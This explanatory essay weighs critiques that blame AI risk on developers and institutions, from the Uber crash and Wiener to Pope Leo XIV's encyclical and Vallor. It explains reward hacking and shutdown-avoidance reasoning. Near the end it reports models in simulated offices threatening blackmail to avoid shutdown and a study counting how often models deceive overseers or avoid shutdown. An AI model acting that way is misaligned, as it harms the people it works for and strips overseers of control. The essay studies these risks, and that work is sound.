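# Critiques that place AI risk in developers and institutions rather than in machines

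## What does it mean to blame developers rather than machines for AI risk?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers fear that a capable system could come to pursue goals that nobody meant to give it. Religious, humanist, Marxist and sociological critics reply that the danger lies in the people and organisations that build the systems, or in an economy that makes careless development profitable. Here, "developer" means the organisation that trains an AI system and the people who direct that organisation. Those who later deploy or use the system are treated as separate parties.

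People can blame the same accident on a machine or on its developers. In early 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make their car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

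That case is easy for the critics because it involved a disconnected brake rather than a machine's goal. A hypothetical version is harder. Suppose nobody touched the brake, but the engineers had trained the driving software by scoring it on quick, smooth trips and deducting points for hard braking. The software learned to brake late, did well on a test track where nobody stepped into the road, and then killed someone in a city. One observer blames the goal the software learned, which was smoothness rather than safety. Another blames the firm, which chose the score, tested on empty roads and released the car anyway. Both descriptions are accurate, and the dispute is over what each explains.

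### The technical threat model

A technical threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system's own learned behaviour could lead to harm. The best-known one ends in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out its steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* before testing the objections to it.

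The argument starts from the difficulty of writing down what people want. Developers train a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers care about. King Midas had the same trouble when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

There is more than one way for a system to learn something its designers did not intend. In reward hacking, also called specification gaming, it scores well in an unintended way, such as by cheating the test. The late-braking car is an example, because it earned full marks under a scoring system that left out safety. In goal misgeneralisation, the scoring may be sound, but the system learns something that only coincided with good performance during training. A car that had learned "stop when the car ahead stops"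 would pass every test in heavy traffic and fail on an empty street. Misalignment is the general term for a gap between what a system does or aims at and what its developers or users intended. Grey and Segerie (2025) stress in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that it can arise even when everyone involved means well.

So far the argument explains only crashes and bad products. To explain catastrophe, it needs what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals benefit from the same intermediate steps: staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. If a system has a 0.9 probability of finishing its task while it runs, and zero once someone switches it off, then preventing the switch-off raises its expected score whatever the task, even if the system has no fear of death. The argument assumes that the system plans far enough ahead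 to take its own shutdown into account, and that its goal does not already include letting people stop it.

How much the gap matters then depends on the system's capability. People will notice that the system is misbehaving and try to correct it. A weak system cannot stop them, but one that surpasses people at strategy, persuasion and finding unknown vulnerabilities perhaps could. In Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument, a system gains this ability through an intelligence explosion, in which it improves its own capacity for improving itself. This is the argument's most demanding assumption, and a weaker one would be enough. The danger arises whenever a system's capability outgrows people's ability to notice and correct its misbehavior, whether that takes a month or twenty years.

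### Where the critics put the cause

This story involves human decisions at every step. Critics focus on those decisions, but they do not all object to the same thing.

Some critics attribute AI risk to the purposes of individuals, and on this view the remedy is better purposes. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) discussed a proposed governing machine that would calculate the best policy for a state. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity, and wrote that the danger came "from what man makes of it". He feared that a person or a small group would use such machines to tighten their hold over everyone else.

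Blaming an organisation is different from blaming individuals, because a firm can do harm that none of its members wants. No engineer at Uber wanted its self-driving car to kill a pedestrian. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, calls one version of this "wilful indifference", in which a system's makers let it cause widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. The natural remedies are law, liability and inspection.

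A third group of critics blames the economic system. Their explanation is structural, meaning that it appeals to rules and incentives that bind whoever holds a position, whatever that person wants. To test for a structural cause, Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose asking whether the risk would fall if one person or firm behaved differently. If it would stay roughly the same, the cause lies in the structure, much as the steepness of a slope contributes more to an avalanche than the skier who sets it off. The facts of the Uber crash don't show whether a more stubborn engineer could have saved a life by keeping the brake enabled, or whether the unit would then have lost its funding to a bolder one.

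Critch and Russell take the structural idea to an extreme in a story they call the production web. Companies automate their management because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper. The automated firms eventually trade mainly with one another and use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, though no one chose that outcome. Competition explains why people hand over control. What the firms do with that control is explained by the objectives their software learned from imitating human executives. Both capitalism and misalignment are therefore needed to explain the outcome.

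The critics' position also has an internal tension, because the more an institution's structure explains a harm, the less sense it makes to blame the individual who happened to hold the post.

### Four claims

The phrase "blame the developers, not the machines" can express any of four claims:

- The *responsibility claim*: humans, and not machines, must answer for harm done by AI.
- The *causal claim*: human choices or institutions explain most of the harm AI does or could do.
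- The *exclusive claim*: a machine's own goals explain none of the harm.
- The *priority claim*: effort should go to reforming people and institutions before technical work on machines.

The late-braking car shows that someone can consistently accept the responsibility claim and reject the exclusive claim. They may hold the firm fully responsible for the death, legally and morally, and also think the car hit the pedestrian because its software had learned to favour smoothness over stopping. With the same firm and street but different learned behaviour, the pedestrian would have lived.

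The word "most" makes the causal claim hard to assess. The death needed both the badly chosen score and the behaviour that the software learned from it, and when two factors are both necessary, we can't calculate which contributed more. Comparing firms is more informative. The claim gains support if careless firms produce far more harm than careful ones using the same methods, and loses some if careful firms still produce systems with unintended aims.

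Even if developers are the cause of AI risk, it does not follow that regulating them should take priority over technical safety work. Driver error plays a part in most road deaths, yet seat belts save lives without making anyone a better driver. Conversely, a person who thinks misaligned goals are the main danger may still put regulation first, because they believe firms will not pay for technical safety work until someone makes them.

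In practice, statements tend to combine these claims without distinguishing them. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly on grounds of catastrophic risk. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a research group critical of the large AI companies, replied with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title refers to a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. The statement attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", which is a causal claim. It then calls on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, which is a claim about priorities. Neither sentence makes the exclusive claim, though a hurried reader could infer it.

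Surveyed experts also assign responsibility to developers without treating them as the only source of risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may revise their ratings. The 272 participants assigned the highest responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. They also gave "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as competition between developers and states, and put its chance of causing a catastrophe within five years at 21.5%, assuming business as usual. That category combines misuse, misalignment and failure, so the rating does not measure concern about misalignment alone. The responsibility rating combined who can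 act on a risk, who should act, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen, so it partly measured causation.

Attempts to count causes run into the same overlap. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications and coded 41% as caused by AI systems, 39% by humans and 20% as other or unclear. MIT Sloan had reported an earlier count of 51% for AI systems and 34% for humans. These figures can't settle the dispute, because the coders recorded each risk as its original source presented it, so the figures reflect how people write about AI risk. The coding also assigns one cause where there may be two. For example, the repository's definition of "AI pursuing its own goals" includes misaligned behaviour that humans may introduce during design.

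According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of reported AI incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Over the same period, the share involving intentional harm also rose, and image, voice and video generators came to account for about half of all reports. These trends most likely reflect a wave of deepfakes, so they provide little evidence about whether other AI systems learn unintended goals.

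### From Wiener's warning to accident, misuse and structure

Wiener began close to the critics of the technical threat model, though he later became one of its forerunners. As late as 1952 he held that machines threatened humanity only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", a line quoted by Samuel (1981) in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. By 1960 he had to account for a checkers program that reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

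Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. He warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules for victory may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Both machines follow their instructions, and they can do this harm without being cleverer than a person because they act too fast for people to intervene.

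*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces today's concern with existential risk to Wiener's essay and reads it as a warning that capable machines may come to question human control and reverse it. The passage where Wiener recalls clever Greek slaves who dominated duller Roman masters supports this reading. In his bottle factory example, however, the problem comes from an owner who gave the wrong instruction.

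Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied within months. He wrote in *Science* that a machine "does not possess a will", and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). This is an early form of the exclusive claim, but Samuel conceded a good deal by allowing for subsidiary intentions, which are close to the instrumental goals of the modern argument and which a programmer can fail to foresee. He also assumed that the programmer had written the rules, whereas developers of today's systems write a training procedure, and researchers must work out afterwards what the system learned.

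Wiener never fully chose between blaming machines and blaming people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, but he attributed it to people: "The danger is essentially intellectual laziness." In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner studied the recurring idea in political thought that technology has escaped human control.

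When governments took up AI policy in the late 2010s, analysts commonly sorted the risks of AI into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels describe only the last step in a causal chain. They added structural risk, which covers both how AI changes the situation people act in and how existing pressures shape AI. For example, if AI helped one state track another's hidden nuclear missiles, both would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if every system worked as designed. At Uber, existing pressures contributed to what looked like an accident.

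Negligence doesn't fit these categories well. A firm that releases a system it has barely tested intends no harm, yet "accident" sounds too lenient. In the discussion beneath a forum post titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the post's point to be that such negligent, unintended events might make up most of the existential risk. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded to him like the word that excused everyone. This is a difficulty for critics who want to blame both a company and the market around it.

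Critch and Russell sorted risks by accountability, using a decision tree based on whether a unified group created the technology, whether its makers expected a major impact, whether they anticipated harm, whether they intended it, and whether they were acting for a state. No branch depends on the machine's goals. A misaligned system would presumably fall under "worse than expected" if its makers had not seen the danger, and under wilful indifference if they had seen it and carried on. Russell is a leading proponent of the misalignment argument, so sorting harms by human accountability does not commit anyone to the claim that the risk lies only in developers and institutions.

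Grey and Segerie use a more recent division into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. They list competitive pressure and corporate indifference separately, as amplifiers that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. Many of the critics would dispute this because they see a firm's haste as the underlying problem and a misaligned system as one of its results.

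## What do religious critics say the problem is?

The most detailed religious account of AI risk as a human and institutional problem is *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), the first encyclical (a formal papal letter on Catholic teaching) of Pope Leo XIV. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, according to Omnes' *«Magnifica humanitas». Full text of the first encyclical of Leo XIV* (2026). That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, from which the Church dates its modern social teaching. The argument about AI is mostly in the third chapter and draws on about seventy-five years of Catholic writing about power.

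### The technocratic paradigm

Paragraphs 92 to 94 discuss the *technocratic paradigm*, Catholic social teaching's term for judging what matters only by efficiency, control and profit. A hospital that rates its nurses only by patients discharged per shift has adopted this paradigm, because the rating gives no credit for sitting with someone who is dying.

Much of the idea comes from Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest and theologian. In a passage from *Power and Responsibility* (1951) that Roberts quotes in a talk on the subject, Guardini calls the exercise of power essential to being human and says that responsibility is what makes it serious. He did not think power was evil, but he worried that it would outgrow the responsibility. Francis (2015) quoted his line that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well" in *Laudato si*, an encyclical on the environment.

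Francis described how the paradigm spreads. People learn to treat whatever is in front of them as formless material that they can possess and reshape. The method works in science and engineering, so they extend it to all of society. Businesses then accept every technical advance that promises a profit, and eventually wanting a life that technology does not organise becomes eccentric. Francis therefore distrusted technical fixes, and wrote that seeking only a technical remedy for each environmental problem hides the deeper problems of the global system. Leo makes the same argument about aligning AI.

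The explanation is partly structural. Francis called it "inconceivable" nowadays to use technology as a mere instrument. Four paragraphs later he wrote that people have the freedom to limit and direct it, citing small producers' cooperatives that had chosen cleaner methods. Both statements can be true if controlling technology is possible but difficult. They don't settle how much to blame an executive who stays in the race because leaving would ruin the company.

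Leo XIV (2026) puts more weight on freedom. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists and others on 30 October, he insisted that the future of AI depends on human choices and that people may have to reject some of its applications.

### Ownership and responsibility

Paragraph 95 turns to the private companies that control AI infrastructure, whose decisions bind people who had no say in them. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note issued a year earlier by the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture, gives a reason why this matters more for AI than for infrastructure such as railways. No single person can oversee the enormous datasets that AI systems use, so it becomes unclear who is accountable, and the note warns that owners could exploit this for profit or to steer public opinion. *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot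 govern alone* (Wagman, 2026) quotes Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who conceded part of this point at the encyclical's launch when he said that AI companies' incentives can conflict with doing the right thing.

Leo does not regard technology as inherently evil, but in paragraph 104 he denies that AI is morally neutral. The two positions are consistent because designers can build a judgement into a tool before anyone uses it. Suppose a city buys a program that ranks families for social housing, and its designers trained it to predict who will pay the rent on time. Even a kind and careful official who uses it will move the poorest families down the list, because the designers have already decided who should get a home.

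If judgement enters at several points, so does responsibility, and paragraph 105 assigns it at every stage. The Vatican had argued for this on the grounds that only a being that exercises freedom and accepts the consequences is a moral agent, so a machine cannot take over anyone's share. Responsibility begins with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, and its users share in it. The shares are hard to assign when a system learns, which the Vatican saw as a reason to build accountability into each step beforehand. But when responsibility is spread this widely and the housing program fails, the designers and the city can blame each other unless someone has written down in advance who answers for what.

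The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, reports that an AI system very likely wrote large parts of the encyclical, and cites analyses by two other writers. Such stylistic evidence can mislead. But even if the analyses are right, Leo signed the text and, by his own rule about users, is responsible for all of it.

In October Leo applied the same reasoning to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. He said that machines are tools, that treating them as legal persons "risks obscuring human responsibility", and that people who are harmed would be left to confront "a faceless entity". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprinted and endorsed the English text of Leo's remarks in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

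Supporters of legal personhood answer that a registered system with compulsory insurance might compensate an injured person sooner than a chain of companies suing one another. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying a special legal status for the most autonomous robots, so that they could be made liable for damage. Corporations are already legal persons, and although they are fairly impersonal, people injured by them do collect damages. Leo's objection is strongest where the new legal person would own nothing, because a developer could then use it to avoid liability for a risky system, leaving nobody responsible for repairing the harm.

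### Who decides what a moral machine is

Paragraph 107 bears most directly on technical safety work. Leo writes that "the so-called 'alignment' of AI with human values" is not enough by itself. Somebody has to choose the values, and at present a handful of companies do. Their choices reach everyone who uses the system, mostly without the users noticing, and one group's moral vision becomes what Leo calls "invisible infrastructure". He adds that people must be able to discuss the ethical framework openly and hold it to shared standards of social justice. He also wants politics to be able to slow development.

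This is weaker than the priority claim. Leo asks for something in addition to alignment, and in paragraph 98 he calls for more scientific research into how AI systems work. An alignment researcher can accept all of paragraph 107 and add that a system nobody can align will not follow a democratically chosen morality either.

Leo's fear also depends on the technical work succeeding. A company can impose its moral vision through a system only if training reliably instills that vision in the system. If training produces something the company did not intend, the danger is different, and choosing the values more fairly would not remove it.

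In paragraph 110 Leo asks for AI to be "disarmed". St. Louis Review's *Vatican news* reported that, at the launch, he said conversations with industry leaders had led him to the word. Among them were "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. In October he tied the paragraph to a rule that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and he encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He also criticises the race for more powerful algorithms, which he attributes to a desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance. Such a race is harder to ban by treaty than a weapon is, since each participant can say that the others started it.

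### "Cultivated" systems and the duty of their developers

Paragraph 111 addresses developers directly and assigns them a special duty, because every design choice reflects a vision of humanity. Leo had sent an earlier version of this idea to a meeting of AI builders in Rome in November 2025. InfoVaticana's *Leo XIV calls for orienting artificial intelligence towards the service* (2025) summarised it as the view that whatever humans create participates in God's creative work and therefore has an ethical and spiritual side.

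Thirteen paragraphs earlier, however, Leo writes that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built". Developers set up a framework within which the intelligence grows, rather than designing every detail, and even they have only a limited understanding of what goes on inside it. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI* was surprised to find the metaphor there, and traced it to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction.

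People ordinarily blame someone for a result only if that person could have foreseen and prevented it, and paragraph 98 casts doubt on whether developers can do either with something they did not design. But developers still choose the training data and the score, how long to test, and whether to release the system at all. They can be blamed for releasing a system they know they do not fully understand. Leo's October address supports this reading, since he said that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

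The harder case is a developer that tested with the best methods available, found nothing wrong, and released a system that later did harm no test had suggested. The developer seems to deserve little or no blame, but a duty to repair the damage does not depend on blame. Under the common law, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however carefully he built the cage, because he chose to keep a tiger. Leo does not draw this distinction explicitly, but in October he asked for clear mechanisms of accountability and for remedies for any harm caused, and a developer can owe a remedy without being at fault.

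Paragraph 98 is incompatible with a strong reading of paragraph 111, on which everything a system does expresses its makers' vision of humanity. The late-braking car did reflect its engineers' preference for smooth trips, but the car that learned only to copy the vehicle ahead doesn't reflect anyone's idea of what a human being is. Explaining that crash requires looking at what the software learned.

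The Vatican's 2025 note has a similar difficulty. It acknowledges that learning systems sometimes follow paths humans cannot reconstruct, but maintains that "they ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". This comes close to Arthur Samuel's 1960 position and to the exclusive claim. The note's next sentence says that human control may diminish as the systems get better at learning independently, but losing control would matter much less if the systems always pursued their assigned goals.

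### Other religious statements

Other religious writers agree with Leo about responsibility more often than about ownership. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories denied that technology can be a moral agent and held that humans alone bear responsibility for moral decisions, almost exactly the Vatican's position. They were bolder than Leo in predicting that AI would surpass many human abilities by a wide margin, and calmer in saying that Christians need not fear it, because God knows what is to come. They warned companies and governments against using AI to violate human rights but, unlike the Catholic critics, did not object to concentrated private power. Other Protestants, including other Baptists, may well see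 it differently.

Jewish and Muslim leaders have joined a Catholic initiative on similar terms. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. In January 2023 it was also signed by Eliezer Simha Weisz, a rabbi on the council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Abdallah bin Bayyah, the Muslim jurist who leads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. The text calls for transparency, inclusion, impartiality, reliability and privacy, and requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. A company can agree to this without giving up market power, which probably helps explain why so many different parties signed. The two men spoke for their own institutions. Their signatures are evidence that they agree with the responsibility claim, but little evidence of how either tradition would judge the encyclical's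 economics.

Buddhist writers start from different premises. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), the philosopher Peter Hershock uses the idea of karma, in which people's intentions shape the situations they later have to live in. He thinks the main danger is that intelligent machines will magnify unresolved conflicts among human values. Like Leo, he places the problem in human purposes, but his argument does not depend on a God-given distinction between persons and machines. A monk on the Buddhist forum SuttaCentral wrote in *Magnifica humanitas: the Papal Encyclical on AI From a Buddhist Monk's Perspective* that it would be unthinkable for him to begin a work as Leo does, with an early appeal to the necessity of belief in Christ. Another member replied that an encyclical is formally a letter to Catholics, who share that belief.

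### Moral claims, factual claims and the critics

Critics have to use moral or theological arguments to dispute that only persons bear responsibility, that nobody should leave the decision to kill to a machine, or that the poor have a claim on the benefits of AI. These are moral claims, which no experiment could prove. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, for example, the Catholic sister and theologian Ilia Delio objects that Leo's answer to what being human means in the age of AI is simply to "remain" human, which she finds too small for the Catholic tradition.

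Other claims can be tested against evidence, including Leo's reference to "the new monopolies of AI". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, replied in *The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026) that monopolies in the antitrust sense are hard to find. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek entered the market in competition with Google, Meta and Alibaba. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing with one another and with IBM and Oracle, and Nvidia leads in chips but has challengers.

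ITIF has the stronger argument about the word "monopoly", since a market with six or seven strong rivals is not one. But Leo's underlying complaint is that a few private companies set the conditions of everyday life for everyone else, and they can do that while competing fiercely. If competition also pushes them to cut corners, as other critics argue, ITIF's evidence of competition would be a reason for concern.

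Libertarian critics think Leo has overlooked the state. Mises Wire's *Magnifica Humanitas, AI, and the State* accuses him of naming private platforms as builders of surveillance but not daring to name governments. The October address partly answers this criticism, because Leo's examples there were target lists and border control databases, which are mostly the work of states. Alden Abbott (2026), in *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing*, a sympathetic but market-minded commentary, observes that the encyclical treats poverty, insecure work, surveillance, platform power and concentrated wealth as connected moral problems. This is a further difficulty, because each connection is a separate factual claim that needs its own evidence.

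The most serious criticism is about what Leo leaves out. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) faults him for not discussing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it, although *Antiqua et nova* had discussed both. Häggström admires paragraphs 98 and 107 but finds it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging document never mentions misaligned superintelligence.

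Häggström suspects that paragraph 99 explains the silence. In it, Leo writes that AI systems have no experiences, body or conscience and do not understand what they produce. Häggström suggests that someone who believes this may easily assume that AI could never rival humanity. Leo has not given that reason, and it would be a poor one, because the technical threat model assumes that AI can plan, not that it has experiences, and a chess program can defend its king without understanding what losing means.

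Defenders reply that Leo chose the right subject. The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* praises him for "not wasting time" on alignment and for addressing harms people suffer now, such as degraded work and damage to mental health. However, Leo does discuss alignment by name in paragraph 107, where he treats it as insufficient rather than silly. A reader of Transformer's article defended him more carefully, arguing that nobody knows whether AI progress will level off or keep accelerating, and that warnings many people find hyperbolic could backfire on the pope.

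A moral teacher may reasonably choose the harms that are easiest to see, but that choice makes it harder to set priorities, because nobody can rank institutional reform against technical safety work without estimating what the technical work might prevent. In October Leo called the lack of effective institutions perhaps the most urgent challenge, and asked for shared standards and independent oversight. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who both prominently argue that AI could escape human control, had spoken at a private meeting just before the audience, according to Marcus. Leo's preference for systems whose consequences people can foresee and control is close to their concern, but he did not mention superintelligence.

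## What do humanist critics say the problem is?

Humanist critics share much of Leo's diagnosis but do not base it on theology. They hold that people are already giving up judgement, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, and that AI is speeding this up. The philosopher Shannon Vallor gives a full recent version of the argument in *The AI Mirror* (2024). The argument goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who turned against the direction of his field.

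### How the mirror argument works

Vallor is concerned with systems that developers train on data about people. *Review of The AI Mirror* (Story, 2024) gives the examples of programs that advise on parole and hiring, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Vallor calls the most advanced of these systems "immense mirrors of human intelligence" (quoted in the magazine Comment's review). A bathroom mirror shows a face without being a second face, and it shows only what is in front of it. Similarly, a chatbot can produce a letter of condolence because people have written many of them, but it misses whatever people never recorded.

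People then mistake the reflection for a mind. Vallor told Nautilus that a century of science fiction had trained them to expect one. In 2022, a Google engineer declared the company's chatbot LaMDA sentient. Vallor sees this as a symptom of a wider habit of confusing fluency with understanding, according to *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror* (Lee, 2025).

Once a machine seems to think, it seems reasonable to let it make judgements, especially where human care is expensive. The last step of the argument comes from virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle, which holds that people become wise or brave by practising. Vallor writes that "we acquire virtues by doing", and she calls the loss of that practice "moral deskilling".

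A parole board might refuse men from one poor district for years. A program trained on its decisions would recommend more of these refusals. The members would come to trust the program because it is consistent, and new members would never learn to weigh a case themselves. After ten years, nobody on the board could notice that the program was wrong.

Vallor thinks AI's reflection of past decisions is dangerous even when it is accurate. Climate change and other new crises call for responses that nobody has tried, but a system built from past decisions tends to repeat them. SSIR's review *The AI Mirror* quotes her comparison with climbing an unfamiliar mountain while looking into a mirror that points behind you.

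Vallor says AI can devalue humanity only because people had already devalued it. As she puts it, "The call is coming from inside the house." This is a causal claim. She comes close to the exclusive claim in a speech printed in New Humanist's *Shannon Vallor gives a speech*, where she says that "AI is not the problem". But she is concerned with the danger to people's moral and intellectual capacities. She could be right about that and still be wrong about whether a misaligned system might kill people.

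Her reviewers find two weak points. Comment's reviewer objects that Vallor never settles what a human being is. She calls humans "machines of a biological sort", and he asks why, if that is so, they shouldn't pass unpleasant work to other machines. He thinks she needs the religious vocabulary that she does without. Story doubts that the confusion will last, because people have learned what a photograph can and can't prove since Arthur Conan Doyle fell for faked photographs of fairies. That is a fair answer to the claim that people mistake machines for minds. It is a weaker answer to the claim that people lose practice, since a driver who knows that a satnav has no mind may still never learn the way home.

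### Why Vallor rejects warnings of machine takeover

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor agrees with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that building powerful, unpredictable systems into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, but she objects to his warning that people may lose control to "superhuman" AI. At a conference in September 2023, she asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio responded by asking whether she didn't think her own brain was a machine.

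Much of the dispute is about definitions. Bengio calls AI superhuman if it outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks", and OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence in terms of "economically valuable work". Vallor argues that anyone who accepts these definitions excludes from human intelligence whatever has no price or no correct solution, such as playing with a child. Outperforming people at a task doesn't make a machine superhuman, just as an aeroplane isn't called superhuman for being faster than a sprinter. Vallor thinks talk of superhuman machines is already harmful, whether or not such machines ever arrive, because it leads people to see themselves as slow and faulty equipment.

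She may well be right about the word, but the technical threat model requires only that a system can plan, whether or not it can love or grieve.

Story reports two further arguments from the book. The first is that fears of takeover come from colonial anxieties about power, much as the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang traces fears of AI to capitalism. The second is that there is no reason to expect a general intelligence to want to dominate anyone. However, instrumental convergence requires only that the system have a goal that being switched off would interrupt, not a wish to dominate.

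Humanist critics also argue that current AI systems are unthinking mirrors and will not lead to general intelligence. Vallor wrote that these systems "can't think their way out of a paper bag", but that claim has become hard to defend. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems.

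### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum created the chatbot ELIZA in 1966. It ran on fairly simple tricks, and he worried that users believed the computer was intelligent. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to a short guide to the book from the Social Science Research Council, deciding is a computation that can ultimately be programmed, while choosing comes from judgement and takes in things that are not mathematical, such as emotion. For example, a program can decide that a prisoner's estimated risk of reoffending falls below a cut-off, but a person still has to choose how much risk to strangers is acceptable for the sake of his freedom.

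Weizenbaum's case for limiting computers was ethical and did not depend on what they are unable to do. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes him granting that they can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes get them right, though "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Since nobody knew how to make a computer wise, he argued, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Better performance alone does not answer this objection. The word "now" leaves open the possibility of a wise machine, although the SSRC guide takes him to mean that computers will always lack wisdom and compassion.

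He also thought the trouble was older than the computer. He quoted the statistician Karl Pearson, who wrote in 1892 that a scientist should strive for "self elimination in his judgments", and said Pearson was urging people to turn themselves into instruments. The computer arrived in a culture that already admired calculation. Vallor's remark about the call from inside the house is similar.

Weizenbaum described a computer's decision as a logical process "which could have only one outcome". Vallor writes about systems that learn from records of what people did, so old habits get into them without anyone writing them down as rules. She also gives a different reason for people to keep hold of judgement. She says that handing over a decision changes the person, which is a factual claim that researchers can test, whereas Weizenbaum's prohibition would stand even if the person were unchanged.

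Neither of them puts much of the blame on developers, but the history of chatbots is some reason to do so. In *The Limits of Computation*, Berry suggests that OpenAI probably chose the chat format for ChatGPT because it lets the software take on a persona. If he is right, users' confusion partly results from that choice.

### Testing the mirror on trained models

If AI systems mirror people, their bad behaviour should resemble things people have done or written about, and changing the text they learn from should change how they behave.

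Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, apply the first prediction to blackmail. In simulated offices, language models facing shutdown have threatened to reveal an employee's secrets. Sornette and colleagues reply that people often do the same when they hold damaging information about someone who controls their future. They place blackmail at the far end of a range that includes ultimatums, debt traps and take-it-or-leave-it contracts, all of which appear in a model's training data. This is an interpretation rather than an experimental result, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The human record includes blackmailers, but also many people who would never consider blackmail. To predict anything from it, Sornette and colleagues would have to specify which part of the record a model will draw on, and when.

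Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more exact test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of writing. Then they gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The extra documents covered scenarios like those in the first results column but not the second.

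| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios like those in the extra documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

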